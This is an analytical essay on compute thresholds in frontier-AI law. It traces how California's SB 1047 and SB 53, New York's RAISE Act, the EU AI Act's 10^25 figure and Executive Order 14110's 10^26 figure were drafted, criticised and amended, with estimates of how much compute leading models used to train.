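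Some opponents attacked the form of the argument. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* called it an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that people who introduce a new technology should have to show that it is safe. The letter said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The precautionary label is accurate, because the burden was on the developer, but "guarantee" overstates the standard, which was to exclude the danger "reasonably".

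Democrats on the science committee of the US House of Representatives made a more serious criticism in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of California's Assembly. They wrote that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI were "significantly underdeveloped". A duty to test is of little use without good tests, and a developer that couldn't get a trustworthy result might never escape the precautions. However, the criticism also applies to Wiener's claim that existing models were safe, which relied on the same kind of tests. If those tests were poor, officials had less reason to feel comfortable about models at 10^25, which would be an argument for a lower threshold.

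### GPT-4 as an example

On the page before Wiener's statement, staff wrote that the threshold was out of reach for all but a handful of organisations, and that "therefore" the bill focused on the most capable models, often called frontier models. They were inferring what a model can do from what it costs. As "today's examples" of frontier models, they listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

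But if Wiener was right that no existing model came near 10^26, the compute threshold would not have covered any of the three. Staff may only have wanted to illustrate the word "frontier", but a senator reading quickly could have concluded that the vote was about chatbots already on the market. Experience with GPT-4 was evidence about models below the threshold, and a senator needed Wiener's reasoning about larger models to draw conclusions about the ones the bill would regulate.

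The bill's definitions made this a little worse by describing a hazardous capability as a capability "of a covered model". On a strict reading, a model outside the bill could not have one, whatever it could do. Wiener presumably meant to report test results when he said that current models had no hazardous capabilities, but under the bill's wording his statement was close to true by definition. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has much the same flaw.

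### The industry coalition's objection

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill from the start. It objected that the bill's definition, "by equating model size to risk", was both too broad and too narrow, because smaller or weaker models could be much more dangerous than large, capable ones. It also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Senate analysis quotes this passage. The coalition repeated it in a May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association and one of the ten signatories.

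Wiener's statement treated a model's size as a reason to look for risk rather than equating the two, and a developer that found no risk could be excused from most of the duties. The coalition had a stronger case when it called the definition too broad, because the developer of a large but harmless model would have paid for the precautions before being excused.

The letter gives no example of a small model that is more dangerous than a large one, but the drafters could have found a good one in Executive Order 14110, from which they took 10^26. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. SB 1047 didn't include this lower figure, either when Wiener introduced it or in its final form, although biological weapons were among the first harms it listed. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under Biden's order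 but far below California's compute threshold, so "too narrow" seems right on this point.

The coalition's prediction that the threshold would become obsolete could mean that developers would soon train models above 10^26, or that they would soon reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. The first would hardly be a defect, since the bill was intended to prepare for those models, but in the second case the threshold would have failed. Wiener's alternative performance test was supposed to cover the second case, but the coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the test meant in practice. The coalition therefore objected both to a fixed number and to a test that would change with the technology, and suggested waiting for federal standards.

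Committee staff agreed with the complaint about certainty. They wrote that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as commonly used. They reported that Wiener had promised to work on the problem. They did not respond to the claim that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

A separate group of opponents objected to the $100 million cost that Wiener added to the definition. In a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), they argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to determine, that officials would have a reason to investigate companies' finances, and that the definition penalised companies for the size of their investment. These practical objections to a measure of scale would apply even if compute predicted danger perfectly.

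### What the supporters said

Staff were much firmer with the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had called the threats "imagined" and without basis in reality. In response, staff named scientists who disagreed, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Both had sent statements supporting the bill.

Neither Bengio's statement nor Hinton's mentions compute. Bengio wrote that AI systems "beyond a certain level of capability" can pose meaningful risks and that developers should test them properly. Hinton wrote that forty years earlier no one, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks were very real. A senator could reasonably take this as expert support for regulating powerful models, but not for identifying those models by counting training operations. A scientist could agree with both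 statements and still prefer a threshold based on test results. Scientists also disagreed about the bill itself. That August, CalChamber (2024) reported that academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had written to oppose it.

Another co-sponsor, the youth organisation Encode Justice, mentioned the 10^26 figure in its testimony. It told the committee that models of this scale would cost at least $100 million to develop, did not yet publicly exist, and would probably emerge soon. None of these claims described what the models would be able to do. The third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was concerned about competition and discussed computing power as a scarce resource that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled.

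One passage in the analysis given to senators does treat compute as a measure of progress towards dangerous systems. It comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which staff reprinted. The letter quotes OpenAI as having written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. OpenAI, a leading developer, evidently thought the link between compute and power was strong enough to base an agreement on, but the passage gives no figure and no evidence for the link.

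Supporters sometimes spoke more confidently outside the committee room. Wiener said in his statement that models above the threshold would be larger than any in existence and might have hazardous capabilities. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says the same models "would be substantially more powerful" than any existing one. This presents a tendency as a certainty, since a badly trained model could pass the threshold without being more powerful. The page is more careful about danger, saying only that models trained in the next couple of years might have the extreme capabilities in question. Wiener told POLITICO that "with more powerful models also comes safety risks", linking capability to risk without mentioning compute.

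### The Assembly's second look

By June the bill had passed the Senate 32 to 1 and reached the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, explained more frankly to legislators how compute could mislead them about capability.

Its staff accepted that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold, and thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause one of the harms in the bill. They said the threshold could be wrong in either direction. With more useful training data and more careful design, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. Or models at 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless", and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others had used ten or a thousand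 times as much compute.

The second case combines two possible reasons to stop regulating models at 10^26. It makes sense to stop if tests show that these models are harmless, but the arrival of bigger models is not a reason by itself, because it doesn't make the older ones any safer. Staff also mentioned the danger of overwhelming the state office that would supervise the models, which is a sensible administrative concern but unrelated to what the models can do.

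Staff said the bill's rule for fine-tuning had a more serious problem. A company that modified someone else's covered model became responsible for it only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model in the first place. Staff compared this threshold with leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might not be reliable. The leak suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Each token takes about the same number of operations in fine-tuning as in the original training, so the fine-tuning would need only about one 65-millionth of the original compute.

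A change in behaviour can be as minor as a new writing style, so the comparison doesn't show that 100 examples could teach a model to design weapons. But a little fine-tuning might undo a model's safeguards, and the added compute would then be almost useless for estimating the added danger.

The committee's solution was to let a state body revise both compute thresholds from 2027, in line with new evidence. This answered the complaint that the numbers would go out of date, but the thresholds would still have been measured in operations. On August 23, five days before the Assembly passed the bill, the coalition objected in a letter to members that the bill still focused on "computing power and cost rather than capability". The letter was published by CCIA (2024), a computer industry association.

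## How did SB 1047's compute test change, and what did later state laws keep?

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated between February and September 2024. The threshold of 10^26 operations stayed in the bill throughout, but legislators changed the conditions around it so much that the final version would have covered a different set of models from the version the Senate passed that spring.

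| Version in 2024 | Training compute | Further test | Status of fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Above 10^26 "in 2024" | Or similar expected performance | Always derivatives of the original |
| April 8 | Above 10^26 | Or similar expected performance | Always derivatives of the original |
| June 5 | Above 10^26 | And cost above $100 million | No longer derivatives above 25% of the original compute |
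| Assembly committee's text, June 18 | Above 10^26, adjustable from 2027 | And cost above $100 million | Covered models in their own right from 3 × 10^25 |
| Final | Above 10^26, adjustable from 2027 | And cost above $100 million | Covered models in their own right from 3 × 10^25, if the cost is above $10 million |

### A threshold designed to fall

The March version covered any model that met either of two tests. The first was a count of training operations. The second applied to a model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would be compared on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

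At first, both tests included the words "in 2024". The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that a drafting error had left them in the first. Read literally, they might have limited that test to models trained in 2024, so a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2025 would have had to qualify under the second. The April 8 version, which followed the committee's hearing, removed the words from the first test and kept them in the second, where they had a purpose.

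They fixed a level of performance. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach that level, so the compute at which the second test applies falls without any new vote. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold in year t is:

C(t) = 10^26 / g^(t − 2024)

If efficiency improved threefold a year, an illustrative rate because estimates vary, the threshold would have fallen from 10^26 operations in 2024 to about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2025 and about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, almost the same as Europe's. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. A model trained with that much compute would have been outside the bill in 2024, but covered if it were trained with 2025 methods.

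This clause relies on scaling laws much more than the number 10^26 does. A lawmaker could choose 10^26 solely because of what training at that scale costs, but the clause makes sense only if people can forecast a model's general performance from its training compute and the date it was trained. The clause also gives the threshold a purpose, which is to keep covering models as good as the ones that worried Wiener in 2024. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities instead moves with the best models.

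But the clause would have been hard to apply. The first test only requires a developer to calculate 6ND, while the second would have required it to predict how well its own model would perform and how well a 10^26-operation model would have performed in 2024, then compare the two. If Wiener was right that no existing model came near 10^26 operations, there was no reference model to test. Even the reference model's predicted loss depended on which constants a developer used in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

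The word "similar" adds more uncertainty. On one fairly ordinary reading, two models are similar if the error that training could still remove differs by no more than 10 per cent. Under the original constants, a developer could come that close to the 10^26 model with about 5.4 × 10^25 operations and no improvement in algorithms, so this reading could have cut the threshold almost in half.

It is also unclear how the clause would have treated distillation. A small distilled model might match the 2024 standard, but the clause covered a model only if its training compute was large enough for that performance to be expected. A developer could have argued that its model did well because of the model it was distilled from, and that nobody would have expected such performance from the compute alone.

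The AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, complained in an open letter that the "similar performance" test depended on "undefined benchmarks". This criticism was fair for the spring versions of the bill, but THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted it on August 19, more than ten weeks after Wiener had removed the test.

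### Why the performance clause went

Shortly before the June amendments, Wiener announced at a town hall that covered models would now have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as exceed 10^26 operations. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, and he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the new definition was meant for a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

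The June 5 version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, added the cost test and deleted the performance clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written that week, describes two complaints behind the change. Critics expected many models to pass 10^26 operations soon, and they feared the performance clause would gradually cover smaller models, including some that scored worse on particular benchmarks but had similar general capability.

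The critics were right that the clause would come to cover models many start-ups could afford to train. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2027. That much compute costs about $2.6 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024.

Whether this is a fault depends on what models at the 2024 standard can do. If one of them can help a novice make a biological weapon, it is still dangerous when a start-up can train it for $2.6 million. There would probably be more such models, and some of their developers would have less money for security. If all these models are harmless, the clause would impose paperwork on more and more companies for no benefit. In June 2024 nobody knew which was true, so the best design would have kept the clause and let officials switch it off once tests showed that models at that level were safe.

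The bill already had something like this for individual models in the positive safety determination, which by June had become the "limited duty exemption". A developer could also claim it for a model that was no more capable than another exempt one. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this exemption dealt well with harmless models that the definition covered by mistake. He supported the bill, and his main complaint about the new definition was that the law would now weaken over time, whereas before the change it would have strengthened.

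He also thought the change might matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A developer that spent less would usually be behind someone else's larger, exempt model, so it could have claimed the exemption anyway. This is persuasive if the larger model is safe. But if the larger model has dangerous capabilities, a model slightly behind it may have them too, and the law would not cover its developer, who would not have had to show anything.

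### How falling prices would have changed coverage

When Wiener added the cost test, $100 million and 10^26 operations were roughly the same threshold. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, wrote in July that training at that scale cost about $100 million. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) had made a rough estimate that spring, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, of about $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 processors, according to Mowshowitz.

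This gap between processors matters because the final text used the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training and didn't specify a processor. A developer that performed slightly more than 10^26 operations might have had a covered model at the A100 price but not at the price of newer chips. The text let the developer assess the cost, provided the assessment was reasonable.

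The June 5 version referred to prices "at the time of training", which the Assembly committee changed to the start of training. This helped developers because rental prices can change during a run of several months, and a company needs to know its duties before it begins. Because the test used market prices, a company with its own data centre could not avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost.

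Since a model had to pass both tests, a fall in the price of compute would raise the amount of compute needed for coverage. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that $100 million buys 10^26 operations when an H100 costs about $2.57 an hour. Below that price, any model that meets the dollar threshold also meets the 10^26 threshold, so the bill effectively has only a dollar threshold.

The next table assumes that $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, that the price of compute then fell by 30 per cent a year, and that algorithms tripled in efficiency each year. The last column converts the cost test's threshold into the compute a developer would have needed in 2024 to get the same performance.

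| Year | Threshold under the performance clause | Threshold under the cost test | Cost-test threshold in 2024 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^27 |

By 2026, a developer could have used about 18 times as much compute before the bill applied as the performance clause would have allowed. Its model could have been as good as one trained with 1.8 × 10^27 operations in 2024, which would have been many times larger than anything Wiener had described as untested. The bill also adjusted the $100 million cost threshold for inflation from 2026, which would have slightly increased the compute a developer could use.

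The cost test would still have covered the leading companies as long as they kept spending more than $100 million on a single training run. It would have exempted models that matched an earlier year's best performance for less than that. This exemption suits a lawmaker worried mainly about unfamiliar capabilities, but not one who, like Wiener, wants to prevent mass-casualty weapons.

### The power to change the numbers

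In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 1047 to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, reset the compute figures from 2027. Committee staff thought 10^26 might prove too high or too low. The final bill gave the power to the Government Operations Agency instead. If the agency did nothing, the original figures would stay in force.

Under the committee's text, the new figures had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. This is a better aim than keeping up with the largest models, because it lets the threshold move up or down. But the committee didn't let the regulator change the $100 million cost threshold, which its staff presented as a reassurance to smaller companies.

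Because the cost test was fixed, the agency could have brought hardly any more models under the bill by lowering the compute threshold. Suppose that in 2027 it found that a model trained with 10^25 operations could help somebody attack a power grid, and lowered the threshold to that level. By Clark's estimate, such a model would cost about $7 million to train, so it would still fail the cost test. The agency could, however, have exempted many models by raising the threshold to 10^27.

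Staff noticed part of this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost figure if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. On Clark's lower estimate, it was already below $100 million before the committee met.

The committee also removed the limited duty exemption. Its staff agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that developers could not sensibly judge a model before training it. They also argued that exempting some advanced models made little sense because the bill was based on the assumption that such models were "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". That assumption goes further than Wiener's argument that larger models were untested and therefore worth testing. It also conflicts with the staff's own statement, in the same analysis, that models at 10^26 might be completely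 harmless.

After June, a model's performance, weak or strong, no longer affected whether the bill covered it. Performance still mattered to the duties the bill imposed, because the developer of a covered model had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

### Fine-tuned copies and smaller models

In the spring versions, a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative of the original model however much new training it had received. Under the June 5 version, it stopped being a derivative if fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Companies that modified a model needed to know that original figure to apply the rule, so the bill required the original developer to provide enough information to calculate it.

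The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which removed the need for that information. The new threshold was slightly higher than the old one for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but much lower for one trained with 10^27, at 3 per cent of the original compute instead of 25 per cent.

Neither rule dealt with the committee's worry that a tiny amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. The committee responded by leaving the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies below the threshold. That gives the developer a reason to make its safeguards hard to remove, but committee staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety after so much later training.

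The final bill may have undone this by accident. As printed in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it treats a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50 would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A court would probably have avoided this result, since legislators plainly wanted the $10 million threshold to protect small companies that modify models and had no apparent reason to excuse the original developer from dealing with cheap modifications.

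One part of the final bill, its whistleblower section, applied to models below the threshold. It protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it was not a covered model. For example, an engineer could have told the Attorney General that a company's small biology model could help design a pathogen. But the protection applied only to people who worked for a developer of covered models, which excluded engineers at companies that made only small biology models.

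The bill's definition of critical harm was also a problem here, because it included only harms that a covered model or its derivative caused or materially enabled. On a strict reading, the small biology model could not cause a critical harm. The whistleblower section makes sense only if a judge reads "critical harm" more loosely there.

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and one of his main objections was to how it measured scale. He asked in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations, or on the system's "actual risks". He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied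 regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

He is right about specialised models, since SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biological models. The performance clause would not have helped, because it compared models on general benchmarks. But this is a reason to add a second category of models to the bill, not to exempt the largest models from its safety duties.

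Newsom also warned that the bill might curtail innovation, yet extending it to small specialised models would burden far more companies. To address both concerns, the state would need a way to find the few hazardous small models without investigating all the rest, and the veto message doesn't provide one.

His objection about high-risk settings fits some harms better than others. A hospital's use of a model to choose treatments is a good reason to regulate hospitals and their software. But the bill was meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons or attack infrastructure, and people who might do that wouldn't register their use with anyone. Kagan had answered a similar criticism at the town hall, pointing out that such attacks were already illegal and that the existing laws would not stop a terrorist group with a powerful model.

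Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied to Newsom's veto message line by line. Newsom said the bill would require certain safeguards and policies, and Mowshowitz replied that this mostly meant having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That fairly describes the bill's central duty, but it leaves out the requirements for a shutdown capability and audits, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

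### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law kept SB 1047's compute threshold but dropped the $100 million cost test, and it has no performance clause.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. This definition excludes the hypothetical weather model that posed a problem under Executive Order 14110. It also excludes specialised biological models of any size, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies at least as strongly to the law he signed.

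The difference in the two bills' duties is probably what mattered to Newsom. SB 53 requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents, and the largest must also write and follow a safety framework. It doesn't require developers to build a shutdown capability, and it has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. These requirements are closer to the light duties Heim and Koessler recommended for crude measures.

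The definition also adds compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. SB 1047's definition did not specify whether to add pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together, and its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

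SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold, which avoids the problem with the words "was trained" in Biden's order. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model. The finished model is above 10^26 operations, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company that adds 10^22 operations to an open model therefore probably doesn't qualify.

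SB 53 bases the extent of a developer's duties on its revenue rather than on the cost of a training run. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

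Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A start-up with almost no sales could raise $2 billion from investors and spend $400 million of it on a training run. SB 1047 would have covered its model in full, while SB 53 would require only the lighter duties. Revenue better indicates whether a company can afford the safety work, since a company with large sales can hire safety staff more easily than a small one can.

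The legislature explained this choice more openly than it had in 2024. It wrote in its findings that the law should track the frontier of AI research and warn the public about serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems, while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need more legislation. The legislature still didn't mention any link between compute and capability in the findings.

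The legislature also drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared at Newsom's request. The report called training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 combines two measures, but neither tests what the model can do.

Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It cannot change them itself, so a new threshold would need another vote. The department must aim to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold as leading developers use more compute. SB 1047's performance clause would have lowered the threshold over the same period.

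The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of interested groups. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The last three considerations favour compute over benchmarks. The department must follow the scientific literature too, but the law doesn't require it to check whether models just below the threshold are less dangerous than those just above.

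### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, a route that California's laws lacked. At Clark's lower price, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, so this route could cover a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute in the main test. The route addressed strong performance achieved cheaply by copying a stronger model, one of the cases that SB 1047's performance clause had left unclear. As compute became cheaper, though, larger distillations would have fallen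 below the fixed $5 million threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and uses California's revenue figure of $500 million to identify large developers. A company covered by both states' laws can therefore use much the same calculation for each, which makes compliance easier. However, New York's agreement with California is not independent evidence that 10^26 is the right number.

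## Why 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the United States?

Neither threshold appears to come from a scaling curve. To derive one that way, a lawmaker would have to choose a target, such as a loss or a score on a test of dangerous skills, and calculate how much compute a model needs to reach it. The result would usually be a number like 3.7 × 10^25, but the drafters in Brussels and Washington both chose round powers of ten. The best evidence about their reasons concerns the models that already existed.

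### How much compute the leading models used

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives these figures for some of the largest models of 2023 and early 2024:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and length of the training run |
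| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and known hardware details |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and rental prices |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's own announcement |

On these figures, every model in the table is at or above the European threshold and below the American one. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

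Anyone can check the GPT-4 estimate roughly. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds, so at full utilisation the total would be:

25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

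At a more realistic utilisation of one third, GPT-4's training compute comes to 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If the leak is right, GPT-4 could not have reached 10^26 even at full utilisation, and it would have stayed under 10^25 only if utilisation was below about 16 per cent. It is therefore fairly certain that GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds.

The figure for Claude 3 Opus is much less certain. Epoch AI used models with known training compute to fit an S-shaped curve between compute and score for each benchmark, then used the curves to estimate other models' compute from their scores. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Claude 3 Opus anywhere from 7.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25, on either side of the European threshold. In the same test, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5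 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24. The Claude 3 Opus estimate has some separate support, because Epoch also describes the model's compute as similar to GPT-4's.

### What European officials said

The clearest official explanation of the EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 11 December 2023, three days after the political agreement on the AI Act. In a set of questions and answers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the European Commission wrote that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 "and likely" Gemini. It said that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, and that it was reasonable to put extra duties on their providers because the models could pose systemic risks. The Commission called compute "a first proxy for model capabilities" and wrote that models trained with more of it "tend to be more powerful", but did not mention a scaling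 law.

This shows why the Commission thought the number was suitable, but it isn't quite evidence of how negotiators chose it. At a press briefing the same day, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, but claimed that lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Gemini. Both accounts could be true if Commission staff proposed a number with those models in mind and the negotiators accepted it without checking which models it would cover. But after the same briefing, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained, with some reason, that it was completely unclear whom the stricter rules were for.

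The drafts are consistent with the Commission's explanation. The 28 November text set the threshold at 10^26, which would not have covered any existing model, according to Epoch's estimates. By 6 December the threshold was 10^25, low enough to include GPT-4. Negotiators plausibly lowered it to cover GPT-4, but the drafts contain no reason for the change.

The Commission's reasoning changed a little afterwards. The European Commission's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2024), a Greek version of the questions and answers dated 1 August 2024, repeats the point about poorly understood capabilities but no longer mentions GPT-4 or Gemini. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". A Commission passage on updating the threshold says it should continue to "single out" those models as the state of the art evolves. That aim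 is a reason to raise the figure as leading developers use more compute.

### What is known about the American figure

Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain why it uses 10^26, and most of the later explanations come from people who didn't draft it. Heim and Koessler wrote that the order's thresholds "are designed to capture future models". They noted that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26, though researchers had estimated that one biological model met the lower threshold of 10^23. Their reading is sensible, but as outside researchers they can't establish the drafters' reasons. Senator Wiener's statement to California's legislators doesn't settle the question either, because he was defending a figure he had borrowed from the order.

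Researchers had proposed compute triggers before Biden signed the order, though Heim and Koessler list only a few such works, including 2023 papers by Anderljung and colleagues and by Egan and Heim. Egan and Heim suggested using compute thresholds to decide which large cloud companies should have to check their customers' identities, and the order's section on foreign cloud customers has a similar aim. That similarity doesn't establish who chose 10^26. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the Biden administration later used 10^26 again to identify "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework. Reusing the figure makes rules easier to follow but is not an independent reason for choosing it.

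There is still decent circumstantial evidence that the drafters wanted early warning. They asked companies to report planned training as well as training under way, and they chose a threshold that no known model had reached in 2023.

### Which position suits which rule

Heim and Koessler divide possible thresholds by their distance from the frontier. In mid-2024 they put models at the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and models above it between 10^26 and 10^27. They considered models above the frontier the most important to include, because such models may have unprecedented dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict. A threshold there also affects few companies, but it may miss a dangerous model that already exists.

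A threshold above the frontier makes sense for a reporting rule like Biden's. Officials who want to know what is coming should hear about a model before anybody has experience with one like it, and it does little harm if they receive no reports for a year. The European duties would have been rather pointless at that level in 2024, because a provider can't report serious incidents or assess the risks of a model that no one has built. A law about the most advanced models on the market therefore needs a threshold that some of them exceed.

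*The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique by the AI developer Cohere, objects that regulators may overlook immediate risks if no existing model is likely to meet their threshold. This is a fair criticism of a law that relies on the threshold alone, but a weaker one of a reporting rule meant to inform regulators about the next generation of models, as long as other rules cover current models.

Later improvements to a finished model are another reason to prefer the lower number. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could eventually perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for future techniques. Lowering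 the American threshold by that factor would produce the European one, although there is no sign that European lawmakers reasoned this way.

### What a factor of ten means

Clark calculated in March 2024 that 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million hours of H100 time, and that 10^26 would take ten times as many. At $2 an hour, with 50% added for bugs and failed runs, he estimated a cost of about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. The European Commission's estimate for 10^25 was higher, at tens of millions of euros. Numerical precision could explain most of the difference, because Clark assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and his method gives about $21 million at the slower 16-bit rate.

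Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French developer Mistral was in the second group. He therefore predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and models than it expected.

Time is another way to measure the gap. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. The time needed for a tenfold increase is then:

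log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years

At the average rate of growth, training compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months, with a range of 15 to 20 months. So if the leading developers have just reached 10^25, officials have roughly a year and a half before the first model at 10^26.

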